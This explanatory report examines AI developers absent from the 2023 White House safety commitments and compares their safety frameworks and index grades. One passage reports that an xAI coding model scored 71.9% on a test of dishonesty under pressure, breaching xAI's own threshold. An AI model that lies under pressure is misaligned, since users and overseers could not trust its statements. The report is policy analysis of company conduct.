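# Frontier AI developers that never signed the 2023 White House voluntary commitments

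## The 2023 commitments and the developers outside them

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence (AI). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which built the most capable AI models at the time. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced earlier in July 2023, did not sign, nor did Mistral AI, a new French developer, or any developer in China.

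In this report, an "absentee" is a developer that builds advanced general-purpose AI models and that the White House never publicly named as a signatory. The term doesn't imply that anyone invited the company to sign or that it refused. Several absentees had barely begun work in the summer of 2023, and a few of them later built frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time.

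### The eight promises and the sixteen signatories

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the commitments under three headings. Under safety, companies promised to red-team their models, which means having their own staff and outsiders attack them to find out what harm they can do. The testers were to look at biological, chemical and cyber risks, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. Companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

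Under security they promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who holds them run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four promises came under trust:

- to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- to publish reports on what each model can and cannot do
- to put research on social harms such as discrimination high on the agenda
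- to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change

The commitments were not legally binding. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised in an NPR interview to use "every lever that we have" to enforce them, and added that the country needed legislation. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), which reported the interview, found no exact plan for enforcing the commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* identified one possible route, noting that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and had already treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Developers that never signed did not risk FTC action for breaking the commitments, because they had not made them.

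The July signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI (a start-up with a chatbot called Pi), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September 2023 the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, on 26 July 2024.

The September group made it clear that a company did not need a frontier model to sign. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI's main business was preparing training data for other developers.

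### The scope clause, and whether it would have caught Mistral 7B

Where a promise in the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only a signatory's "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. This exempted every model already on the market and any later model that was not more powerful overall. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, describes the announcement as notable for targeting frontier models so explicitly and lists what it left out.

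Five of the eight commitments have this limit: red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, and publishing reports. The other three (sharing information, researching social harms, and using AI to address society's problems) apply to a signatory regardless of what it builds.

The companies that joined in September signed a different clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for that round, limits some promises to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This was a much stricter test for a company well behind OpenAI, since its next improved model would be covered even if GPT-4 remained far better.

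Mistral's first model shows how much depended on the wording of the commitments. Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023, fifteen days after the second round of companies signed. It was small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and open-weight, so anyone could download, run and alter it.

Even if Mistral had signed the July text, the five promises limited to more powerful models would not have covered Mistral 7B. The model was good for its size, and Mistral presented it as a rival to somewhat larger open models, but it was far less capable than GPT-4. Mistral could have released it without red-teaming or a report and still have complied.

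The September text, by contrast, probably would have covered Mistral 7B. Its scope clause compares a new model with the company's earlier ones, and on 12 September Mistral had released none. The more sensible reading is that a first model is in scope. If the clause applied only to companies with an earlier model, every newcomer's first release would be exempt, however powerful, which can hardly have been the intention. Mistral would then have been committed to internal and external red-teaming and to publishing a report with the results of its safety tests. The testing might have been light, because signatories had to consider each danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". If Mistral had signed in October instead, Mistral 7B would have been the baseline for later models and therefore exempt.

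Neither version would have stopped Mistral from releasing the weights. The security commitment protects unreleased weights from theft and leaks but doesn't restrict deliberate releases. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had agreed to release weights only when they intended to, but that the commitments didn't specify how they should decide. Meta, a signatory, was already publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models.

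The commitments' coverage was incomplete both because some developers had not signed and because some models would have been exempt even if their developers had. Grok-1, xAI's first model, scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own November 2023 test results, so the July clause would have exempted it, as it would have Mistral 7B.

### Who the absentees were

Twelve developers stand out among the absentees that existed by the end of 2023.

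| Developer | Country | Founded | First notable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | 2023 (announced 12 July) | Grok-1, November 2023 |
| Mistral AI | France | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| Databricks | United States | 2013 | Dolly, March 2023 |
| Midjourney | United States | 2021 | Midjourney image generator, 2022 |
| DeepSeek | China | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |
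| Alibaba | China | 1999 | Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen), April 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | China | March 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2019 | GLM-130B, August 2022 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 2018 | Jais, August 2023 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Falcon 40B, May 2023 |
| Naver | South Korea | 1999 | HyperCLOVA, May 2021 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 1969 | Gauss, November 2023 |

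Three of the non-signatories that later drew the most attention had nothing to test or report on when the first companies signed in July 2023. xAI had been announced nine days before the seven signatories went to the White House, and it had no model. Mistral says its first employee joined on 5 June, less than seven weeks before the ceremony. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, began that July.

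None of the twelve non-signatories was a frontier developer in 2023. GPT-4 led the field all year, and none of them had a model that matched it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, probably came closest with Falcon 180B, a very large open-weight model released in September 2023. Midjourney was among the leaders in image generation, but image generators are not general-purpose models, so it belongs in this group only loosely. Databricks, a data-software company, built language models mainly for its business customers.

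Some of the developers that did not sign later caught up with the leading companies. xAI is the clearest case, since its Grok 3, released in February 2025, competed with the best models from OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek had come close a month earlier with R1, which roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu followed during 2025 with open-weight models not far behind the best American ones. Mistral had come close with Mistral Large, released on 26 February 2024, which ranked just behind GPT-4 in Mistral's own tests. Databricks and the Gulf and Korean developers did not get that close.

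Other companies did not yet exist when the commitments were announced in 2023. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, started in June 2024, a month before Apple signed. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, opened in February 2025, after Biden had left office.

### The evidence on invitations and refusals

Nobody has published a list of the companies the White House approached. Officials' remarks suggest that other companies could join, at least in principle. Michigan Public reported that, on a call with reporters the day before the July announcement, an official expected other companies to see that they too had obligations and said "we welcome them choosing" to join. The remark does not make clear whether companies were supposed to ask to join or wait for an invitation.

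The reason xAI never signed does not appear to be public. In November 2024, the trade publication FedScoop contacted all sixteen signatories to ask whether they would stand by their promises under Donald Trump, and it also looked at Musk's company. Its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had ever asked xAI to join or whether xAI's leaders had declined.

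As early as July 2023, Benzinga's *Elon Musk Preaches AI Regulations Left And Right, But Got Snubbed* presented xAI's absence as another deliberate exclusion, after Musk had not attended a White House meeting on AI in May or another event in June. The article offers no evidence that anyone at the White House considered xAI and left it out. It also reports that Musk had publicly applauded the administration's efforts on AI safety, which makes it a little harder to assume that xAI refused on principle.

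Musk and the Biden White House were certainly on bad terms. Biden's staff had left Musk's car company Tesla out of an electric-vehicle event in 2021, and Musk called the president "a damp sock puppet in human form" the next year. But Musk met senior White House aides to discuss AI on 13 September 2023, one day after the second group of companies signed, according to Fabian (2024), in *Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden's term*. A White House official confirmed the topic of the meeting; there is no record of whether the commitments came up. The visit is evidence that the administration was willing to talk to Musk about AI, but not that it invited him to sign.

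xAI's lack of a product better explains its absence from the first two rounds. The administration had applied a similar test in May 2023, when it left Meta's Mark Zuckerberg out of an AI meeting. An official explained that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products (Mollman, 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited to its A.I*). Meta signed the commitments eleven weeks later, so the May guest list did not decide who could sign. Apple's late signing also supports the product explanation. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, called it "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products Apple had launched in June 2024 (Tech Brew, 2024, *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI*).

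This remains an inference, and it doesn't hold for xAI after it released Grok-1 in November 2023. By the time Apple signed, xAI had a chatbot on the market and, like Mistral, had signed a separate set of safety promises at a summit in Seoul. Neither lack of a product nor a general dislike of pledges explains why it was still missing from the White House list. Perhaps neither xAI nor the White House saw a reason to bring up signing again.

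There is even less evidence about why Mistral did not sign. Neither the company nor any White House official is known to have said whether it was invited. Mistral is French, but being foreign did not exclude a company, at least if it came from a close ally. Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British, and both signed in September 2023, though the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) wrongly refers to the fifteen earlier signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies". Mistral's newness is a better guess for why it was absent in July 2023, but a weaker one for the months after it released Mistral 7B.

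Databricks and Midjourney were established American companies, and their reasons for not signing are just as unclear. In August 2023, Senator Mark Warner pressed both companies and four other non-signatories (Mistral, Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI), according to his office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI later signed.

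The evidence on why the four Chinese developers did not sign is mostly circumstantial. The White House named twenty governments it had consulted while preparing the commitments, including France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but not China. American officials were warning at the time that China might try to steal the leading companies' models, and the promise to guard model weights addressed that fear. Inviting Alibaba or Zhipu to sign would have seemed inconsistent with that promise. Still, no official is on record as saying that Chinese companies were unwelcome, and none of the four is known to have asked to join.

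The consultations do not explain why G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung did not sign. Their governments had a chance to comment on the commitments, but that does not mean the companies were invited to sign them.

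## What critics said about the missing companies

### Senator Warner's letters

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most direct complaint about the missing companies. On 16 August 2023, less than four weeks after the first seven companies signed in July, he sent letters to their heads and to the heads of six AI companies that had not joined: Apple, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Databricks, Scale AI and Stability AI.

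In announcing the letters, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner complained that the commitments were not "fully comprehensive in scope or in participation". On participation, Warner (2023) told each of the six that he had hoped to see their company on the list, and asked them five questions:

1. Were they talking to the administration about joining?
2. Were they already doing some or all of what the commitments called for?
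3. If not, would they commit to doing it?
4. Would they go further, above all by preventing the use of their models for sexual images of people who had not consented, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), real-time facial recognition, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons?
5. What else did they think the commitments should include?

Sen. Mark Warner had already complained about the commitments' scope to President Biden three days after the July announcement, in a letter that his office's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023) reproduces in full. Warner worried that the promises applied largely to the most advanced models, while less capable ones could be misused most often, partly because more people used them. He also pointed to the growing number of capable open-source models, but he did not mention missing companies. In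 August he asked the seven signatories to apply every commitment to their less capable models too.

The White House partly did this in September, when the second group's text compared each new model with its developer's own best model rather than the industry's best. There is no evidence that Warner prompted the change.

Both of his complaints applied to Mistral. Six weeks after he wrote to its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, the company released the small, open-weight Mistral 7B without having signed the commitments.

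Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September 2023, less than four weeks after Warner wrote to them. Six other companies signed the same day without having received a letter from him, so the White House was evidently recruiting on its own, and the letters may not have prompted the two signatures. Apple did not sign until July 2024, and Midjourney, Mistral and Databricks never joined.

Answers to Warner's first question would help show which companies the White House had approached. No published reply from any of the six is known.

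Warner did not write to xAI. The company had no model, but that does not explain the omission, because he wrote to Mistral, which had none either. Four of the six companies he wrote to had already received a letter from him in April, before Musk announced xAI. He added Mistral and Databricks in August and did not explain how he chose them.

### Other complaints about who was missing

In July 2023 the press mostly noticed Apple's absence. Android Authority called the company "noticeably absent", and AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* said the reason was unclear. The Washington Times (2023) mentioned in its report on the commitments that Musk had launched xAI that month, but in a passage about fears of dangerous AI. Apart from Warner's letter to Mistral, criticism from that year of xAI or Mistral for not signing is hard to find. That is understandable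 for July, when neither had released a model, but less so for the last months of the year, when both had.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Nextgov (*Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*) that commitments had to reach beyond a few well-known companies to anyone "building systems that impact people's lives". He also wanted them to cover civil rights and access to vital services. On this view, the missing companies included thousands of businesses that would never train a frontier model, and adding xAI and Mistral would have made little difference.

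Other critics doubted that a longer list was the right goal. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) warned that the promises fell well short of bills already before Congress and could become an excuse to delay them. Ee and O'Brien also wondered whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. If they blocked it, signing up every missing company might have made matters worse, because a complete list would have made legislation look less necessary. Warner avoided this problem by telling both groups of companies that the responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

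### How well the signatories kept their promises

Whether it mattered that a company didn't sign depends partly on what the signatories did afterwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, which they based on phrases taken word for word from the eight commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

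A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scale AI and Stability AI, the other two companies that signed after hearing from Warner, each scored 37%.

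The sixteen companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the lowest average for any commitment. Eleven of them scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. These eleven may still have protected their models, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Some of the eleven barely develop models. The scoring could also be generous, since several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they had no model that produced either.

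Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Inflection AI's score supports that suspicion. It was the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and it scored 37%, the same as Scale AI and Stability AI. The other six July signatories averaged 74%. They were very large technology companies or very well-funded AI developers, with staff to run tests and write reports. Inflection is an imperfect comparison because Microsoft had hired away most of its employees in March 2024, but signing early did not guarantee a high score.

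The scores can't show that signing changed what any company did. The researchers scored only signatories, so nobody knows whether Databricks or Mistral would also have reached 45%. They also didn't score the signatories' conduct before July 2023. Their searches went back to the start of that year, so some of the work they credited may have predated the commitments. For example, OpenAI earned its points for rewarding people who report flaws, but it had launched its reward programme in April 2023. A proper test would apply the same thirty indicators to signatories and non-signatories, before and after the signing.

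### How the absentees compare

Researchers have since graded signatories and non-signatories together, although not on the 2023 commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclosed about their data, their models and how people used them. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 points out of 100, and Mistral was just above them. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. The 2023 commitment on public reporting covered some of this information, since it asked signatories to publish safety evaluations and known limitations.

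But two other absentees, the American company Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, came second and third. Both develop language models for businesses. IBM, a signatory, came first with 95 points. The published scores and group averages imply a mean of about 48 for the six signatories in the index and about 35 for the seven absentees. Most of that gap is due to IBM, and without it the signatories average about 39. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored high much more consistently than signatories did.

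The researchers also asked each company to prepare its own report, and those that did scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Of these six, only Anthropic had signed the White House commitments. A company that doesn't like answering researchers' questions may also be less likely to sign pledges, in which case its absence from the White House list would be a sign of its secrecy rather than the cause.

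The split looks much clearer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded companies from 0 to 4.3. Zhipu is now called Z.ai.

| Developer | Signed the 2023 commitments | Score, July 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- |
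| Alibaba | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

Every company that had signed the White House commitments ranked above every company that had not. In the previous edition, in December 2025, xAI ranked fourth without having signed, while Meta, a signatory, ranked sixth. All of these companies had decided whether to sign long before then, so signing cannot explain why Meta later overtook xAI.

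The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its grades reflect those priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute also based its grades partly on a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that customers can download its models and build in whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models independently.

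Mistral has a point about controls, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But this doesn't explain why it has no published safety framework, which is one of the problems the Future of Life Institute told it to fix. Openness doesn't explain its low transparency score either. Wan and colleagues did not count Mistral's main model as open, and the developers whose models they did count as open scored higher on average than the rest.

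### Whether the promises were worth making

Not signing the 2023 commitments made little difference if they required little of companies. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop in November 2024 that the promises were broad and not "game-changing commitments". Many of them covered work the companies were probably going to do anyway. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in most of that work even if the commitments disappeared.

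This argument is persuasive for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were already testing their models and publishing safety research by mid-2023. It is less persuasive for xAI, which had no model to test at the time. A promise could have changed the most at a company without established safety practices.

The usual reply is that a public promise, even a vague one, gives outsiders something to check. Google and Salesforce did publish updates on their progress, and a year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven July signatories what they had done about each commitment. Six answered. Wang and colleagues could not have built their thirty indicators without the text of the commitments. In his letters, Warner could also ask the signatories to extend what they had already agreed to, whereas he had to ask the other six whether they would agree to anything.

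But the wording limited how much anyone could check. "Protecting children" might mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots, and the White House never specified which. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They questioned whether such general commitments are meaningful. Outsiders also criticised xAI and Mistral without a promise to judge them against, as both indexes show.

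A promise gives critics a standard that the company itself has accepted. Because xAI never signed, critics can fault it for disclosing very little but not for breaking its word to the Biden White House. Even this advantage depends on someone continuing to ask signatories about their promises. Of those FedScoop contacted, Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep their promises under Trump, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI talked about working with the new administration, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

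## How the Seoul commitments brought in xAI, Mistral and others

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House signing, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Seven of the sixteen initial signatories, including xAI and Mistral, had not signed the White House commitments.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when a risk becomes too great. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to:

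- assess the risks of its models throughout their development and use, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one

Seoul signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below their thresholds. The 2023 commitments had no equivalent. Companies agreed to red-team their models, but the commitments didn't specify what should happen if the testers found something alarming.

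The Seoul text also repeats the 2023 commitments almost completely, in a list of "current best practices" that includes all eight White House promises. By affirming that list, xAI and Mistral accepted most of what they had never signed in 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the American commitments among the agreements that the new ones built on.

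The Seoul commitments had a different scope, though. They apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. They would have covered a model equal to GPT-4, which most of the July 2023 promises did not. But Mistral 7B and Grok-1 would have been exempt from all of the Seoul commitments, rather than from most, as under the July 2023 promises.

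Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and several supporters expected laws to follow. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

### Who signed in Washington, in Seoul or in neither

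Of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, nine had signed the White House commitments in 2023. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Four more companies joined just before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Nvidia had signed the White House commitments, but Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for programming, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had not. The additions brought the total to twenty companies, ten of which had not signed the White House commitments.

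Six signatories of the 2023 commitments did not join the Seoul commitments: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of them was a leading developer of general-purpose models, so joining would have required little of them.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed neither set of commitments, nor did Databricks or Midjourney. Zhipu, which is also Chinese, signed in Seoul, so nationality alone doesn't explain why the other Chinese developers didn't. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed a domestic pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, it came from a research institute under China's industry ministry and asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and assess how people might misuse advanced AI. None of the three has published a framework of its own.

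### Which companies published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, the list had twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories.

| Framework by December 2025 | Signed the 2023 commitments | Absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | G42, Magic, Naver, xAI |
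| Partial | IBM | Samsung |
| None | Inflection AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eight of the ten companies that had signed both sets of commitments delivered a framework, compared with four of the ten that had signed only the Seoul commitments. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu had still published nothing by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index.

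The Seoul commitments don't explain all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed. Five of the seven remaining White House signatories published one. That is still a higher share than among the absentees, but the groups are small, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have far more staff to write such documents than most of the absentees.

The absentees that published frameworks weren't clearly worse than the White House signatories at including what they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Three of the four absentees (G42, Magic and xAI) had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as did six of the eight signatories. Equal shares of the two groups also had conditions for halting a release. But only two of the absentees, G42 and Magic, had conditions for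 halting development, compared with six of the signatories.

G42's framework had all nine elements. Campos (2025) said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote G42's framework. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds.

METR counted whether an element was present, which is little evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies and found that even a company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would get only slightly more than half the available marks, about three times the median score. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

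### xAI's framework, from February 2025 to June 2026

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It met the deadline in form only, because the thresholds were missing. The draft named tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, but where the limits should have been, xAI (2025) printed "X%" and an example. The example for the virology test was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models 35.4%, so a real limit of 15% would have required strong safeguards.

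In a second draft ten days later, xAI still left the choice of tests and limits to "a future version". Between the two drafts, it released Grok 3, its first frontier model. The first model clearly covered by its Seoul promises therefore came out before xAI had set any thresholds.

xAI had given itself until 10 May 2025 to finish the framework. Dataconomy reported that it missed the deadline, and pointed out that Musk had often warned about the dangers of AI. The same article cited a SaferAI study that called xAI's risk management "very weak".

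The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the Paris deadline. By then xAI had also released Grok 4. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and it contains two numerical limits:

- A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
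- A model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI also listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon for which its models should refuse detailed help, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies, and said that it used filters to block those topics. It had no similar list for cyberattacks. There it relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional.

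About a week after setting its limit on dishonesty, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded the limit with a score of 71.9% on MASK. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified this by saying the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just within the limit.

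xAI's explanation is hard to accept, since the framework makes no exception for coding models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, made this point in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He also noted that xAI had not said whether it met its other limit, on restricted questions. His larger objection was that the limits would prove little even if xAI kept to them, because MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that causes a disaster by pursuing aims its developers never intended. A model could be honest in the test and still be dangerous, or lie in the test and be too weak to do much harm.

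Two revisions followed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, adapted the document to a new California law. It kept both limits and adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. xAI also required the employees responsible for each risk to carry out periodic audits, but it did not add an independent auditor.

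The second revision changed much more. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, follows the terms of the European Union's code of practice. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and covers large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company also says it will continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, which brings the framework closer to the Seoul promise on halting development. xAI no longer plays down cyber risks and says that frontier models can already give meaningful help with attacks.

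But xAI has removed both numerical limits and the names of the tests. It says it uses "a set of benchmarks" and reviews "risk tiers", but publishes neither. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, and outsiders can't do that with xAI's current framework. The old limits were poor measures of catastrophic risk, but the one on dishonesty was precise enough for critics to catch xAI breaking it within days.

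xAI isn't the only company to have bent its own rules. Gallagher describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without all the safeguards that its framework appeared to require, and then called the wording "ambiguous". That month Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. All four had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The promise that most clearly set Seoul apart from the 2023 commitments has therefore weakened even at the companies with the most detailed frameworks.

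### What Mistral has published and said

Mistral signed on the same day as xAI but has not published even a draft safety framework. The Future of Life Institute looked for a Mistral framework to grade but could list only the text of the Seoul commitments. It also found no detailed description of how Mistral intends its models to behave, and no commitment to tell governments about serious incidents.

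Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't made public, since it signed the EU's code of practice, which also calls for one, but under the Seoul commitments it promised to publish it. Mistral could also argue that it has no frontier model and therefore nothing to report on. This argument has some merit, since its models have usually trailed the best American ones, but Naver and G42 were further behind and still published frameworks.

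Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been sceptical of the risks that the safety frameworks are meant to address. In 2024 he called existential risk ill-defined, said there was little scientific evidence for it, and doubted that language models could help people make biological weapons. In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He thinks large companies exaggerate the dangers to win regulation that would shut out smaller competitors, and that AI's influence on how people think and vote is a more urgent problem.

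Mistral signed a text about severe risks and could have used a framework to explain why it considers them low, even if Mensch is right about his competitors' motives. He has also said of Mistral's military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which developers should consider how people might use and misuse their models.

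Zhipu hasn't published a framework either, though its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke in Seoul of the need for "robust safety measures". In October 2025 he also signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scepticism therefore can't be the whole explanation for missing frameworks. Reviewers for the institute criticised Zhipu for leaving severe risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

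### How reviewers graded the developers

In the institute's July 2026 index, every White House signatory ranked above every non-signatory. The index covers 37 indicators across six areas. Outside experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed descriptions of what each grade means, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

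| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- | F | C- | F | D | F |
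| Alibaba | No | D- | F | C- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F | F | D- | F |

xAI's framework earned it a D, the best grade of any absentee in that area. Reviewers found some of its analysis of threats useful, but said that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act on the thresholds, which made them "effectively non-binding". They also found "gaping holes" in its testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They were working from the August 2025 framework, so these criticisms don't take the June 2026 revision into account.

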